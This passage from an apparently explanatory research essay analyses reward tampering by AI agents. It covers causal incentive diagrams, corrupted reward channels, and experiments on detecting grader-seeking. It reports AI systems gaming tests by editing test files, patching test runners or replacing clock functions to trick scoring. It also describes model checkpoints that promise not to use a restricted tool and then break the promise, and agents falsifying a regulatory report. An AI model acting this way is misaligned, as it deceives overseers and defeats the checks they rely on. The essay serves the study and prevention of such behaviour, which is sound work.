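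A longer path survives this change. The reward function at time 2 guides the agent's next action, which affects later states and rewards:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

An agent that takes this into account may have an incentive to preserve its reward function, even when people want to correct it. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the optimal such agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. To remove this path as well, designers can make the agent plan as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions, although it won't. This deletes the arrow $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ from the diagram of the agent's objective. The optimal agent then neither avoids the user nor steps on the value tiles, and it collects diamonds as intended.

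A different design, direct learning, gives the agent the goal of maximising the reward function the user intends, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about that function. The causal diagram has no arrow from the agent's actions to the user's intentions, so the agent cannot tamper with them. Under further assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative. That goal can still lead to harm, because an agent could get more information by forcefully interrogating the user.

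The larger drawback of direct learning is that the agent needs a likelihood function, which specifies how probable each piece of feedback would be under each possible intention. Nobody observes the intended reward, so the agent cannot learn this function from data within the model, and the designers have to specify it. If they assume that feedback comes from a roughly rational user, the function will be wrong about feedback that the agent has corrupted. Direct learning removes the tampering path from the diagram, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on an assumption that the agent cannot test with its data.

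These results also require other arrows to be missing. For example, the reward function must be "private", meaning it has no direct effect on the rest of the environment. Privacy would fail if the agent could change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. It would also fail for the repair agent if a build step generated code from the expected outputs in the test file, because altering the file would then change the program. Everitt and colleagues concede that their assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts, but they see an advantage in writing the assumptions down so that designers can judge each one case by case.

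### Where the diagram comes from

All of this assumes the overseers have the right diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their method requires known causal relations and does not measure how strong an incentive is. In an appendix, they compare two diagrams that produce the same distribution of outcomes under every policy but have different incentives.

Such a pair is easy to construct for the repair agent if we give it a batch of bugs it cannot fix and assume that honest work never alters the test file.

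- In one system, an attack alters the file, and the altered file lets the run pass. The diagram is $D \to X \to U$.
- In the other, an attack patches the program that runs the tests so that it always reports success. The patch also alters the test file as a by-product, but the runner ignores it. The diagram has the arrows $D \to X$ and $D \to U$, with none from $X$ to $U$.

In both systems, a run has an altered file and passes if and only if the agent attacked, so the two systems produce the same logs at any given attack rate. But restoring the file just before scoring would turn every pass into a failure in the first system and change nothing in the second. The incentive is on the test file in the first system and on the runner in the second. Overseers who saw that altered files always went with passes might protect the file, which would achieve nothing in the second system. Everitt and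 colleagues conclude that a full analysis of incentives requires a causal model, although they leave open exactly which incentives strictly require one.

Designers can often settle such a question by reading the code, which is why the position is strongest for software. But the agent acts in the system they actually built, which can differ from the one they meant to build. The models that replaced a computer's time function to trick a scoring pipeline used a route that few people would have drawn. In a diagram with only $D$, $X$ and $U$, the clock is part of the arrow $D \to U$, because that arrow stands for every influence on the score that bypasses the test file. The theorem rules out incentives one variable at a time, and only for variables in the diagram, so a proof that the agent has no incentive on the test file does not rule out an incentive on the clock.

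A correct diagram can also mislead when another part of the system learns. Everitt and colleagues give the example of actor-critic methods, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The critic's score for an action does not depend on the state the action produces, so by the criterion the actor has no incentive to control that state. But because the critic learns to predict the real reward, it gives high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, and the actor behaves as if it were trying to reach those states.

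Something similar could happen if overseers stopped running the tests and scored the repair agent with a learned predictor of whether an edit would pass. The test file would no longer lie on a path to the score. But if the training data included successful attacks, the predictor would give attacks a high score. Everitt and colleagues propose that the single-decision criterion applies when no other mechanism adapts to the relevant intervention.

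### Influence without an incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the removal of paths into a general training method. The paper calls part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for that part and deliberate action can easily make it worse. The agent evaluates each action as if a default action had determined the state of the delicate part.

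With the numbers from the previous section and honest work as the default, an attack would score at most 60% and honest work would score 64%, so the optimal agent works honestly. This works in a single step with known probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot identify the corresponding effects over longer periods. Designers may therefore know from the diagram which quantity to train on and still be unable to estimate it.

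The method also requires the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. A test file that a build tool overwrites in 10% of honest runs is unstable. Overseers can show that a state is unstable by finding normal behaviour that damages it, but Farquhar and colleagues call proving stability an open challenge.

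They relate stability to a problem they credit to Armstrong and Gorman. An agent with no incentive to influence a variable may still influence it systematically if the variable carries information about the utility. For example, in a mobile game, an agent picks each new player's first opponent and earns reward when the player buys items. A sword and a mace are equally good, but the mace is flashier and costs more. Players who lose to a mace come to overrate maces and buy one, while players who lose to a sword buy a sword. To stop this manipulation, the designers tell the agent to predict purchases from the player's *original* ranking of the weapons, as in the redesigned recommender.

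However, losing to a mace also teaches a player how to fight with one. In the data, knowledge of maces and an inflated opinion of them always occur together, so a predictor that attributes the purchase to the opinion fits every observation as well as one that attributes it to the knowledge. Telling the two apart would require players who learned to use a mace but kept their original opinion, and the data contain none. The redesign works if the predictor uses the opinion, but if it uses the knowledge, substituting the original opinion makes no difference and the agent keeps choosing opponents with maces.

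One reply is that the criterion was meant to cover only instrumental goals. Everitt and colleagues renamed their "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect, and Carey defines a separate "impact incentive" that covers both. This reply describes the theorem fairly, but it doesn't help the designers of the game, whose agent acts exactly as it would if it were manipulating players on purpose. They could instead draw the player's knowledge as a separate variable and hold that at its original value too, which would fix the example. But each substitution removes some of the information the agent uses to do its job, and after enough of them the designers might as well choose opponents at random.

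The objection does not refute the theorem. The proof does not apply to a predictor that uses knowledge as a proxy for opinion, because such a predictor does not compute the quantity in the designers' diagram. But this means the guarantee covers a trained system only if each learned component computes what the diagram assumes, and in the game no amount of the available data would confirm that.

### Proving that a path is missing

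If overseers know that the causal diagram lacks the path an incentive requires, they can conclude without any data that the incentive is absent, but no finite number of runs can prove that the path is missing. Suppose the overseers lock the test file and try to alter it 1,000 times, and the lock holds every time. If the lock actually fails once in 10,000 attempts, they had about a 90% chance of seeing this result. More attempts with the same result would lower the highest plausible failure rate, but never to zero, and the theorem requires zero.

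The remaining possibility is not always negligible. An agent that could make 10,000 attempts on that lock would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The overseers' attempts also cover only the methods they thought of, and a more capable agent may find others.

The overseers therefore have to base their confidence that the path is missing on knowledge of how the system works, such as the operating system's permission rules or the fact that scoring runs on a machine the agent cannot reach. Data can more easily refute that knowledge than replace it. One confirmed change to the locked file would show that the arrow exists, but the overseers would still have to find out whether changing the file raises the score.

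## The case that no amount of data is enough

A sceptic would argue that overseers may never learn whether a system has an incentive to tamper with its reward, however many runs they log or experiments they perform. The score they would use to check may itself be false, and the definition of an incentive compares outcomes that never occur in the same run.

### When the score may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They model such cases with two functions. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is what a state $s$ of the world is really worth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The corruption function $C_s$ converts that worth into the reward the agent observes:

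$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The agent sees the states, its own actions and the observed rewards, but never $\dot R$ or $C$. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its world would get. Since the agent doesn't know which world it is in, Everitt and colleagues judge a policy $\pi$ by its highest regret across a class $\mathcal M$ of possible worlds.

Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. In that case, every policy satisfies

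$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi)$$

so even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ instead of $\dot R(s)$. The mirror world's corruption function first undoes this reversal and then distorts the result as in the original world. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way.

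Suppose the repair agent works on 100 bugs, and in one world the best policy earns a true reward of 90 and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns 70 in that world has a regret of 20. In the mirror world, the same behaviour earns 30 and the policy that was worst in the first world earns 90, so the agent's regret is 60. The two regrets add up to 80 whatever the agent does, because any reward it gains in one world it loses in the other. At least one of them must therefore be 40 or more, which is half the worst policy's regret of 80.

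The theorem covers every policy, including those that experiment. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the cake reward is the corrupt one. Overseers who judge repairs only by the score have the same problem, because more runs just give them more scores from a measure whose accuracy is in question.

### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a state is worth only while it is in that state. If a shower short-circuits the agent's reward sensor, every reading the agent gets about the shower comes from the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a person might carefully evaluate a situation the agent is no longer in.

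They illustrate the difference with two states, each worth 0 or 1, when the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts its readings. Suppose an ordinary agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading might be false, so the true values could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). An agent with decoupled feedback gets readings for both states while in either one. If it reads (0, 1) both times, the true values must be (0, 1), because any others would mean that both states corrupt its readings.

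In general, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's value in one of two ways:

- from at least one state that it knows to be free of corruption, or
- from more than $2q$ states, when at most $q$ of them are corrupt.

The repair agent's overseers could use the first case by running the original tests on a machine the agent cannot reach. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. The overseers could use this by sending each repair to five reviewers, provided the agent can mislead at most two of them and the others always judge correctly.

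Limiting the amount of corruption is not enough without the second viewpoint. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt and the agent can move freely between all the risky ones. Even an agent that tries to maximise the *true* reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence about it, can do almost as badly as possible. After exploring, it settles on whichever state looks best given its prior beliefs. But the class contains another world with the same observations, where that state has the minimum reward and a different state has a reward of 1. With 100 risky states, the agent's average loss approaches 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

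Decoupling isn't enough without the limit either. If every viewpoint may be corrupt, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every viewpoint is wrong in the same way. Five reviewers who all rely on the same mistaken specification will agree, and a majority vote will produce the same mistake. Their agreement therefore cannot establish the value of $q$, which has to come from knowledge of the reviewers.

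In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) limit the form of the corruption instead of the number of corrupt states. At each step, their agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to every rating the agent might request in a given state, so the added amount favors no action over another and cancels out of the average training update. In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper, but agents trained this way did not.

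The assumption would fail if the repair agent changed the supervisor's tests so that they favoured one kind of program. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption excludes many realistic forms of corruption.

Sometimes a single piece of outside information is enough. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a game in which a scorekeeper reports which of two options pays. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and both explanations predict the same reports forever. One independently verified result shows which is true, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops.

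The models did not use the verified result equally well to identify lying and honest scorekeepers. Qwen2.5-72B always recognised a lying scorekeeper, but it called an honest one a liar 38% of the time even when nothing had changed. It made no errors in that situation when the prompt stated the answer outright. These were older open-weight models that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Identifiability concerns what the data imply, and these results illustrate that a system reading the data may still draw the wrong conclusion.

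### The world or the sensor

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even if nobody has corrupted the reward signal so far, an advanced agent cannot learn from its past rewards what those rewards were for.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box fits the agent's history just as well as the hypothesis that the reward is the number the camera sees. For an agent that repairs programs, the two hypotheses are that it scores 1 when the program works and that it scores 1 when the test file reports a pass. As long as the file has always been accurate, no past run favours either hypothesis.

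The agent can tell the two hypotheses apart by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, but doing so is itself tampering. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. No experiment can refute the second in the same way, because the reward does come from the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent may decide that the sending of the reward was what satisfied its designers, and that "no observation can refute that".

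Overseers might try to teach the distinction by staging a few such tricks in training and marking the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen discusses this idea in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. If the overseers mark a reward as invalid by pressing a button, the agent can adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees *while nobody is pressing the button*, which also fits all the new data. This hypothesis is more complicated than the original, and Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether enough complications of this kind would stop an agent from considering the sensor hypothesis at all.

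This ambiguity leads to tampering only under further assumptions. The agent must be able to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, plan rationally under uncertainty, and test the hypotheses without losing much. It must also find the sensor hypothesis reasonably plausible before testing it. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail this last condition, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. A repair agent is more likely to meet it, because it already has to understand files, permissions and test runners to do its job, so the sensor hypothesis adds little complexity to what it knows.

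Overseers face a version of the problem, because an agent whose learned goal is to write working programs may leave the same logs as one whose learned goal is to pass tests.

### Three models that no experiment separates

Even if the overseers trust every score and can set the agent's action and the file to whatever they like, they may be unable to tell whether the set-up contains an instrumental control incentive. Three models, unrelated to the earlier pair A and B, show why.

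As before, $X$ is 1 if the file is altered, and $U$ is the score. An attack always alters the file. Honest work alters it half the time, because of the build tool, and always scores 0, because the bugs are too hard. Runs in which the agent attacks pass half the time, whether the overseers leave the file alone or force it into either state. $U_{1,x}$ denotes the score of a run in which the agent attacks and the file is in state $x$.

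- **Model A** has one hidden fair coin $W$, worth 1 or 0. It sets $X_0 = W$, $U_{1,1} = W$ and $U_{1,0} = 1 - W$.
- **Model B** is the same with the two score functions swapped, so $U_{1,1} = 1 - W$ and $U_{1,0} = W$.
- **Model C** uses three independent fair coins, one each for $X_0$, $U_{1,1}$ and $U_{1,0}$.

The coin $W$ could stand for which version of a library is installed on the machine, if nobody records it. The new version makes the build tool overwrite the expected outputs. Which version is installed also determines whether the attacking agent's shortcut code matches the altered outputs or the original ones.

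Overseers can set the action, the file or both. The last three columns give the share of runs that pass in each model.

| Action | File | State of the file | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | not set | altered in half of runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | set to intact | intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | set to altered | altered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | not set | altered | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
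| Attack | set to intact | intact | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Attack | set to altered | altered | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The models agree in every row. If the overseers let the agent choose its own action, they get a mixture of these rows, in proportions that depend on how often it attacks. The agent cannot see the coins, so its choices carry no information about them. Ordinary logs are also mixtures of these rows.

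An attack earns 1/2 on average and honest work earns 0, so every optimal policy attacks. Whether it has an incentive to control the file again depends on $U_{1,X_0}$, the score of an attacking run with the file as honest work would have left it. For models A and B there are only two cases each:

| Model | Coin | File after honest work, $X_0$ | Score with that file, $U_{1,X_0}$ | Actual score, $U_1$ |
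|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $W=1$ | altered | 1 | 1 |
| A | $W=0$ | intact | 1 | 0 |
| B | $W=1$ | altered | 0 | 0 |
| B | $W=0$ | intact | 0 | 1 |

In model C, the coin for $X_0$ only selects which of two other fair coins decides the score, so the average is 1/2. The three answers are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}] = 1 \text{ in A}, \quad 0 \text{ in B}, \quad \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ in C},$$

while $\mathbb{E}[U_1] = 1/2$ in all three. The incentive exists in A and B because the two averages differ, and it doesn't exist in C.

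Models A and B also differ in whether altering the file helps the agent pass. In B, every pass depends on the attack having altered the file, while in A no pass does, and the alteration eliminates half of the agent's possible passes. Overseers who wanted to cancel the passes that the alteration produced would have to cancel every pass in B and none in A, even though the data are identical.

The data do not even narrow the range of possible values for $\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}]$. If a second hidden coin makes a run follow A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, every entry in the table of experiments stays the same. The expectation then equals $q$, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

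Pearl's formula for the natural indirect effect gives 0 for all three models because it uses only quantities on which they agree. That value is correct for C but wrong for A and B, which violate the formula's assumption of independent errors by using one coin for both the file and the score. An overseer cannot detect this violation from the table.

### Which counterfactuals experiments can test

Experiments can help answer some questions about what would have happened. The logs and one trial, for example, were enough to calculate how many file-altering runs would have passed with the file intact. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) comes close to denying this when it rules out answering any retrospective counterfactual from interventional information alone. Shpitser and Pearl worked out exactly which of these questions can be answered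 when the overseers know the causal diagram, including which variables share hidden causes, and have the results of every possible experiment.

The method draws a copy of the diagram for each imagined situation and merges the variables that must be equal across copies. It then groups variables connected by hidden common causes. Experiments cannot determine the answer if and only if the question involves two conflicting values of the same variable within one of these groups. This means that one value directly affects a member of the group, and the other either directly affects another member or is an observed value that belongs to the group.

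The incentive on the test file meets this condition. Its left-hand side is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}] = \sum_x P(U_{1,x} = 1,\; X_0 = x).$$

Each term sets the action to 1 for the score and to 0 for the file. The action directly affects both the score and the file, and in models A and B the coin $W$ connects them.

If the overseers knew that the file and the score shared no hidden cause, each term would split into $P(U_{1,x}=1)\,P(X_0=x)$. Both factors come from the table of experiments, and the sum is $\frac12 \cdot \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac12 = \frac12$. Without that knowledge, the question is untestable. Shpitser and Pearl proved that their condition is exact, so no other analysis of the same experiments would help.

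A simpler pair of models from their proof shows the difficulty. An action influences two outcomes, which also depend on the same hidden coin flip. In the first model, both outcomes equal the coin under one action and its opposite under the other. In the second, both always equal the coin. In every experiment on either model, the two outcomes match, and each is 1 half the time. But if we compare the first outcome under one action with the second outcome under the other action, for the same coin flip, they never match in the first model and always match in the second.

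### Smaller classes of models

These impossibility results depend on how many models the overseers are willing to consider. The no-free-lunch theorem requires a class of models that contains every mirror world. For an accurate test file, the mirror world is one in which the same file passes exactly the faulty repairs. Overseers can rule out that world by auditing one repair that passes and finding that it is good, but the file could still misreport the repairs nobody audits. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since a class with every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state precisely what the connection is.

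Shpitser and Pearl take a similar view of counterfactuals. The statistician A. P. Dawid had argued that researchers should avoid them because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that only a formal analysis can separate the testable ones from the rest and identify the assumptions that would make the others testable. One such assumption is linearity, which lets experiments determine every counterfactual. It doesn't help with the repair agent, because a linear model would make an attack add the same amount to every run's score when the file is held fixed. The table of experiments contradicts this, since honest work always scores 0 while an attack scores 0 in some runs and 1 in others.

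A weaker assumption does settle the example. Suppose the overseers know that the file can be changed only by deleting checks. A program that passes the full list must also pass a shorter one, so altering the file can never turn a pass into a failure. If it turned any failures into passes, attacking runs would pass more often with the file altered, but they pass equally often either way. The state of the file therefore makes no difference to whether any attacking run passes, and the agent has no incentive to control it. This rules out A and B, and also C, in which some runs pass only with the intact file. The overseers could not learn from the pass rates that deletion is the only possible change, but they might learn it from the file's permissions.

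## The case that overseers can run the experiments they need

Models A, B and C show that no experiment can answer some questions about tampering. An experimentalist would reply that overseers mostly need to know other things: what an agent gains from access to its test file, whether training pushes it to use that access, and whether it would tamper if it expected to benefit. These are all questions about interventions that overseers can carry out on a software agent. They can put copies of it in different surroundings, retrain it under another reward, and change what it believes about its grader. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, expect their experimental method to be most useful where experiments require few resources, as in software simulations.

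### Sealing and opening the test file

The simplest experiment randomises access. Before each run, a coin flip decides whether the agent can read and write the test file (open) or do neither (sealed). The overseers then compare the pass rates:

$$P(U=1 \mid do(\text{open})) - P(U=1 \mid do(\text{sealed}))$$

The coin flip doesn't depend on how hard the bug is, so this comparison doesn't require a causal diagram or the independent-errors assumption. It identifies the total effect of access on the score, which includes everything the agent does differently because it has access.

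Some of that may be legitimate. Suppose 50% of runs pass with the file sealed and 80% pass with it open. Perhaps the tests contain a function name that the bug report left out, and an agent that can read them repairs the program in 80% of runs. Or perhaps the agent still repairs the program in only 50% of runs and deletes the failing checks in another 30%. The trial gives an effect of 30 percentage points either way.

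Overseers can learn more by restricting read access and write access separately. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, it worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by modifying tests. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning engineering, tests two protections. One scores the work with a clean copy of the evaluation code, and the other stops the agent from reading the test data during training. The benchmark runs agents with neither protection, each one alone, and both, so researchers can check whether an agent blocked from one way of cheating uses the other more.

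Even so, write access has honest uses, such as updating a test that is out of date. To separate the honest gains from the false ones, overseers need a measure of real repairs. Assume that with the file sealed, a run passes exactly when the agent has fixed the bug. The total effect is then the sum of two differences:

- the pass rate minus the rate of real repairs, both with the file open
- the rate of real repairs with the file open minus the rate with it sealed

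In the earlier batch of hard bugs, the agent that attacked the file passed 95% of runs and fixed 50% of the bugs, while honest work fixed 60%. If the agent attacks whenever the file is open, access raises the pass rate by 35 points. False passes add 45 points, and the time lost to the attack subtracts 10. These figures are averages over groups of runs, so this breakdown needs no cross-world assumption. *RewardHackingAgents* makes a similar comparison by checking each reported score against a trusted one. Without a trusted measure, overseers can measure only the total change in the pass rate.

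### Retraining under a changed mechanism

Overseers can also change how actions lead to scores, retrain the agent, and see whether it learns to behave differently. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

They illustrate it with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese in 70% of attempts (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left gets it in 30%. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough attempts to notice, it will start trying to go left.

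The experimenter here has changed a *mechanism*, the rule that determines a variable, and given the mouse a chance to adapt. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, would change only the outcome. For the repair agent, restoring the test file before scoring a single run likewise changes only the outcome. Restoring it in every training run changes the mechanism, and the agent may learn that attacking the file doesn't help.

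Kenton and colleagues use such changes to work out which variables are decisions and which are utilities, meaning outcomes the agent values for their own sake. They vary one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and record which other mechanisms respond. A variable counts as a utility if some decision rule still responds to its mechanism after the experimenter cuts off all the variable's downstream effects. The cheese passes this test, but the mouse's position fails because the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A variable counts as a decision if its rule responds to a utility's mechanism in this way and stops responding once the variable itself has no effects.

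For the repair agent, the overseers could train four copies from the same starting point. If the agent tampers only as a means to a higher score, the results should look like this:

| What determines the score | Test file | What the trained agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The editable test file | writable | attacks the file |
| The editable test file | locked | works honestly |
| A protected copy | writable | works honestly |
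| A protected copy | locked | works honestly |

The lock changes the agent's behaviour only when the editable file determines the score, so the file is a means to the score. If the third copy also attacked the file, the procedure would classify the state of the file as something the agent values for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, with every decision and utility labelled, under five assumptions. Among other things, training must find an optimal policy after every change, the agent must not switch between equally good policies for no reason, and the experimenters must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. Real training runs find only approximately optimal policies, and retraining a large model for every change would be expensive.

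The procedure can still expose mistakes in a hand-drawn diagram. For example, the diagram for the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks contains no path from the user's influenced opinions to the reward. But if the designers change how users react to posts, collect new logs and rebuild the system, the click predictor changes, and so does the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret the policy change as a sign that the system is influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

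The results also depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the score, the procedure may label the test file as the utility, because the file is then the last thing they can see the agent responding to. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the results also depend on which variables are marked as mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent in the mouse example when some variables are marked this way, but finds none in essentially the same causal model without those marks.

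A correct diagram also doesn't settle every question about incentives. When Kenton and colleagues remark that access to experimental data makes identification "trivial", they are referring to the structure of the system. Models A, B and C give the same results however the overseers set the action and the file, including when they replace the file's mechanism with a fixed rule. The procedure would therefore produce the same diagram for all three, although only A and B contain an instrumental control incentive on the file.

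### The same reward with a different learner

Retraining can give different results even when the reward stays the same, because the learning algorithm also affects which incentives an agent acts on. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe what they call the first published method for testing this. They say that an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does pick it up. They were particularly concerned with learners that improve their performance by changing the data they will see later. A news recommender could do this by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

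They built two very simple environments, which they called unit tests after the small checks programmers run on individual pieces of code. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error on the current step but removes the error from the other number's variance on the next. A learner fails the test if it uses this trick.

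The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The designers tell the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation, which is the incentive the designers wanted to keep hidden.

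Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even with the reward unchanged. Each learner was still optimising for the present, but the selection step favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier moves. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs even without a selection step. Those runs used a specially chosen memory and starting state. Without such a start, the algorithm always learned to defect.

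Overseers who clear a set-up with one training method would therefore need to retest it when they change methods. A test may also miss an incentive because the learner is too weak to discover how to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests simple to make this unlikely, but it is harder to rule out in realistic environments. In their simulated news recommender, population-based training increased the shift in readers and their interests only once accuracy exceeded 60%.

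A remedy that works in a unit test may not work elsewhere. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit the next. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the unit tests, but made no significant difference to the recommender trained with population-based training.

### Changing what an agent believes about its grader

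Retraining experiments show what a training process tends to produce. Kenton and colleagues accept that, by their definition, the agent is usually the training process rather than the finished policy, because a frozen policy no longer adapts. They compare the frozen policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

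Overseers can also experiment on a finished model, because a language model can behave differently when its beliefs change. Højmark and colleagues did this by giving copies of one model different beliefs about what their grader rewards.

The easiest way to tell a model what its grader prefers is to state it in the prompt. The researchers tried this and could detect reward-seeking, but could not tell which of two training checkpoints (saved versions of a model) had more of it. A model may recognise a stated conflict between its grader and its users as a test, and then do whatever it thinks the evaluator wants. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader by fine-tuning it (training it further) on documents written by another language model.

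The documents include news articles, internal memos, style guides and academic papers, all describing a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotes. They describe only what each authority wants, never how an AI system responds, because the model could imitate a described response. About 4,600 documents describe each authority's preference. Most of the preferences concern coding style, such as single or double quotes, where neither option is more correct and a model has little reason to choose one except habit or a wish to please someone.

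In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about only one authority at a time. They had trained the model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents saying that European Union law favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and started writing list comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted about as much whichever authority the documents named, so the researchers could not tell from the shift whom it was trying to please.

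The contrastive gap removes this ambiguity by setting the grader against another authority. If the users want the opposite style, a copy that follows the grader can't be doing so on their behalf.

Højmark and colleagues validated the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. For instance, the grader-pleasing model used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and the users didn't than when the users wanted them and the grader didn't.

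The method did less well with the user-pleasing model. On three of four sets of tasks, its average result slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards the users without fully reversing that preference. That is plausible, but it means the method is better validated for comparing versions of a model than for determining which authority a single version puts first.

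### Broken promises and larger shifts

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of each conflict. The checkpoints sided with the grader increasingly often as training went on, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and uncertain on some others, including realistic agentic exercises.

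They then tested a preference with more at stake. An agent needs a restricted tool to complete a coding task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if it promises never to use that tool. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other has learned the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which each checkpoint made the promise and broke it:

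| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint responded far more strongly to what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second environment, where an agent would face bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks with hackable tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. Switching the grader's preference changed the use of list comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack rewards. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15. The documents contained nothing about test files, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than editing test files.

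### Why transcripts are not enough

Transcripts of an agent's work are observational data, so overseers can rarely use them in place of an experiment to establish why the agent acted as it did. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, uses a rubric that marks reward hacking as "present" if the transcript shows that the agent attempted it, and "effective" if the attempt could plausibly have changed the reward. The second judgement is "a possibility judgment, not a causal estimate". For example, an agent that weakens a test may get no extra reward because the grading system overwrites the test file before scoring.

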